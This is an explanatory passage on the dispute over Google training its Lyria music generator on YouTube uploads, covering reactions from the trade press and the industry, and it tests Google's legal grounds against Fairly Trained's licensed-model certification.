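Google's argument in June that musicians had licensed their songs by uploading them drew harsher criticism than the rights statement had. Complete Music Update contrasted the argument with YouTube's 2023 promise to "embrace AI responsibly together with our music partners". It concluded that "partners" meant labels and distributors with negotiated contracts, and excluded independent artists who upload their own videos.

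It also objected that Google kept its training data secret and then used the musicians' lack of evidence against them. The article is partly satirical, and its description of uploaders as "stupid" is the publication's joke about Google's attitude. The quoted passages from Google contain nothing similar.

Complete Music Update called the argument "a really bad look" for YouTube, which has spent years courting musicians, but left open whether the platform's reputation would suffer. It considered YouTube more careful about AI than Google DeepMind. The article does not quote a label, a trade body or any musician outside the case, so it shows one trade publication's opinion rather than the industry's position.

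Music 3.0's *If You Upload To YouTube You Give Consent For AI Training* (2026), a 19 June post on a music-business blog, complained that "no one knew this" and suggested that even YouTube may not have known until the argument became useful in court. That is exaggerated, since YouTube had written in 2024 that it used uploads for AI applications. But a musician who knew that could easily have missed that Google would treat the upload license as permission to build a music generator. The post also describes fair use too narrowly, as a claim that the music serves an educational purpose, when commercial uses can also qualify.

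Musicians answered Google in court by arguing that permission to use songs "in connection with the service" does not cover training a competing generator, according to MLex's *Musicians defend US claims against Google over YouTube uploads* (2026).

### The industry's praise for YouTube's December changes

Music companies were more willing to comment publicly when YouTube announced new limits on AI-generated music on 4 December. Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, called the decision to exclude fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts "a very meaningful step". The singer Daddy Yankee welcomed the tool that detects imitations of voices because it would let artists keep control of what belongs to them. Jonathan Strauss, chief executive of Create Music Group, praised YouTube for working with its partners. All three comments appeared in Diab's announcement on YouTube's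 blog. Sony and Warner also support the voice detection tool, according to *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts* (Boles, 2026).

None of the three comments mentioned training, which the changes do not restrict. Flynn (2026) reported in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* that fully AI-generated tracks can still earn advertising income under the new protections. Artists cannot yet earn money from the voice imitations that the tool finds, although they can from matches in Content ID. Diab told her that musicians who use Lyria to assist their work should still be able to earn revenue and appear in recommendations. Tidal, a rival streaming service, will ban fully AI-generated music from 9 December.

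### Consent, payment, credit and disclosure

Critics of AI training usually demand some combination of consent, payment, credit and disclosure. Consent means that a developer gets permission before training on someone's work. Payment can be a one-time fee or a share of later income. Credit can mean naming the artists whose work is in a dataset, or identifying whose music influenced a particular generated track, which is much harder. Disclosure means telling rightsholders or the public what the developer used.

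Ed Newton-Rex, who runs the certification body Fairly Trained, has made the most detailed case for consent. He founded an early AI music company, Jukedeck, and resigned from Stability AI in November 2023 because the company regarded training on copyrighted work as fair use. In his February 2024 article on the first Lyria, he objected that training before asking rightsholders denied them "a level playing field for negotiations".

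Newton-Rex compared Lyria unfavorably with Google's early work on Magenta. He said the Magenta team had trained its models on public-domain classical music or on recordings it had commissioned, and he hoped Google would return to this approach. Google partly did so in 2025, when it trained Magenta RealTime on stock music, although the contracts for that music are not public. Newton-Rex is not known to have commented on Lyria 3 itself.

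Fairly Trained emphasizes consent because it expects payment and credit to follow. A rightsholder who can refuse can also set a price or ask for credit. This works best for rightsholders with bargaining power. Universal can reject a bad offer and still find other customers, but a little-known musician may have to accept standard terms or stay off an important platform.

Consent may also come from someone other than the person who made the music. Fairly Trained accepts a label's permission but acknowledges that some creators think developers should ask them individually. A label may license a recording without satisfying everyone who performed on it, as the American Federation of Musicians' lawsuit over payment and credit for session players shows.

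Musicians also have trouble judging the likely payment, and so deciding whether to participate, when developers keep the terms confidential. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Axios in *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) that the company shares revenue with rightsholders, but he would not reveal the financial terms.

### Google's three grounds and the Fairly Trained test

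To earn the certification, a developer must show that all of its training data falls into one of four categories. According to Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, the developer may use:

- material that someone with the necessary rights has explicitly provided for training under a contract
- material under an open license that suits the use
- material in the public domain worldwide
- material that the developer fully owns

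The blogger Tim Boucher quoted a Universal executive who welcomed the certification when it launched in January 2024 and said it would help people identify AI tools "trained on lawfully and ethically obtained materials". The certification sets a stricter standard than Google's rights statement because a legal right to use a recording is not always enough to pass.

| Google's ground | Would it satisfy the test? |
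|---|---|
| Terms of service | Probably not, because uploaders do not explicitly provide their songs for training |
| Partner agreements | Yes, if the contract provides the music for training and the partner controls the necessary rights |
| Applicable law | No, if Google relies on fair use or a similar exception for copyrighted music |

The first answer is only "probably" because Fairly Trained has described its rule in two ways. In its launch announcement, it said it would certify models that use no copyrighted work without a license, and that licenses could take various forms. If the Chicago court decides that YouTube's upload license covers training, Google could argue that it meets this description. But under Fairly Trained's detailed requirements, the rightsholder must explicitly provide the material for training. YouTube's US terms do not mention training, so Google could fail this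 test even if it won the lawsuit.

Some uploads might qualify in other ways. YouTube's Creative Commons option lets musicians offer a video under an open license, but Fairly Trained would have to decide whether that license suits AI training. Very old music might be in the public domain, but both the composition and the recording would need to be free of copyright everywhere. A modern orchestra's recording of Mozart would usually not qualify.

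Partner agreements are the clearest way to pass, although an ordinary streaming or Content ID contract would not be enough. Every recording has to qualify, so a large licensed catalogue would not make up for a smaller collection that Google used under fair use.

The certification also has weaknesses. Fairly Trained reviews developers' written applications and may ask for more information, but its published requirements do not include an independent inspection of the dataset. Developers must keep records of the data used to train each model but do not have to publish them, so a musician could learn that a company was certified without learning whether her songs were in the data.
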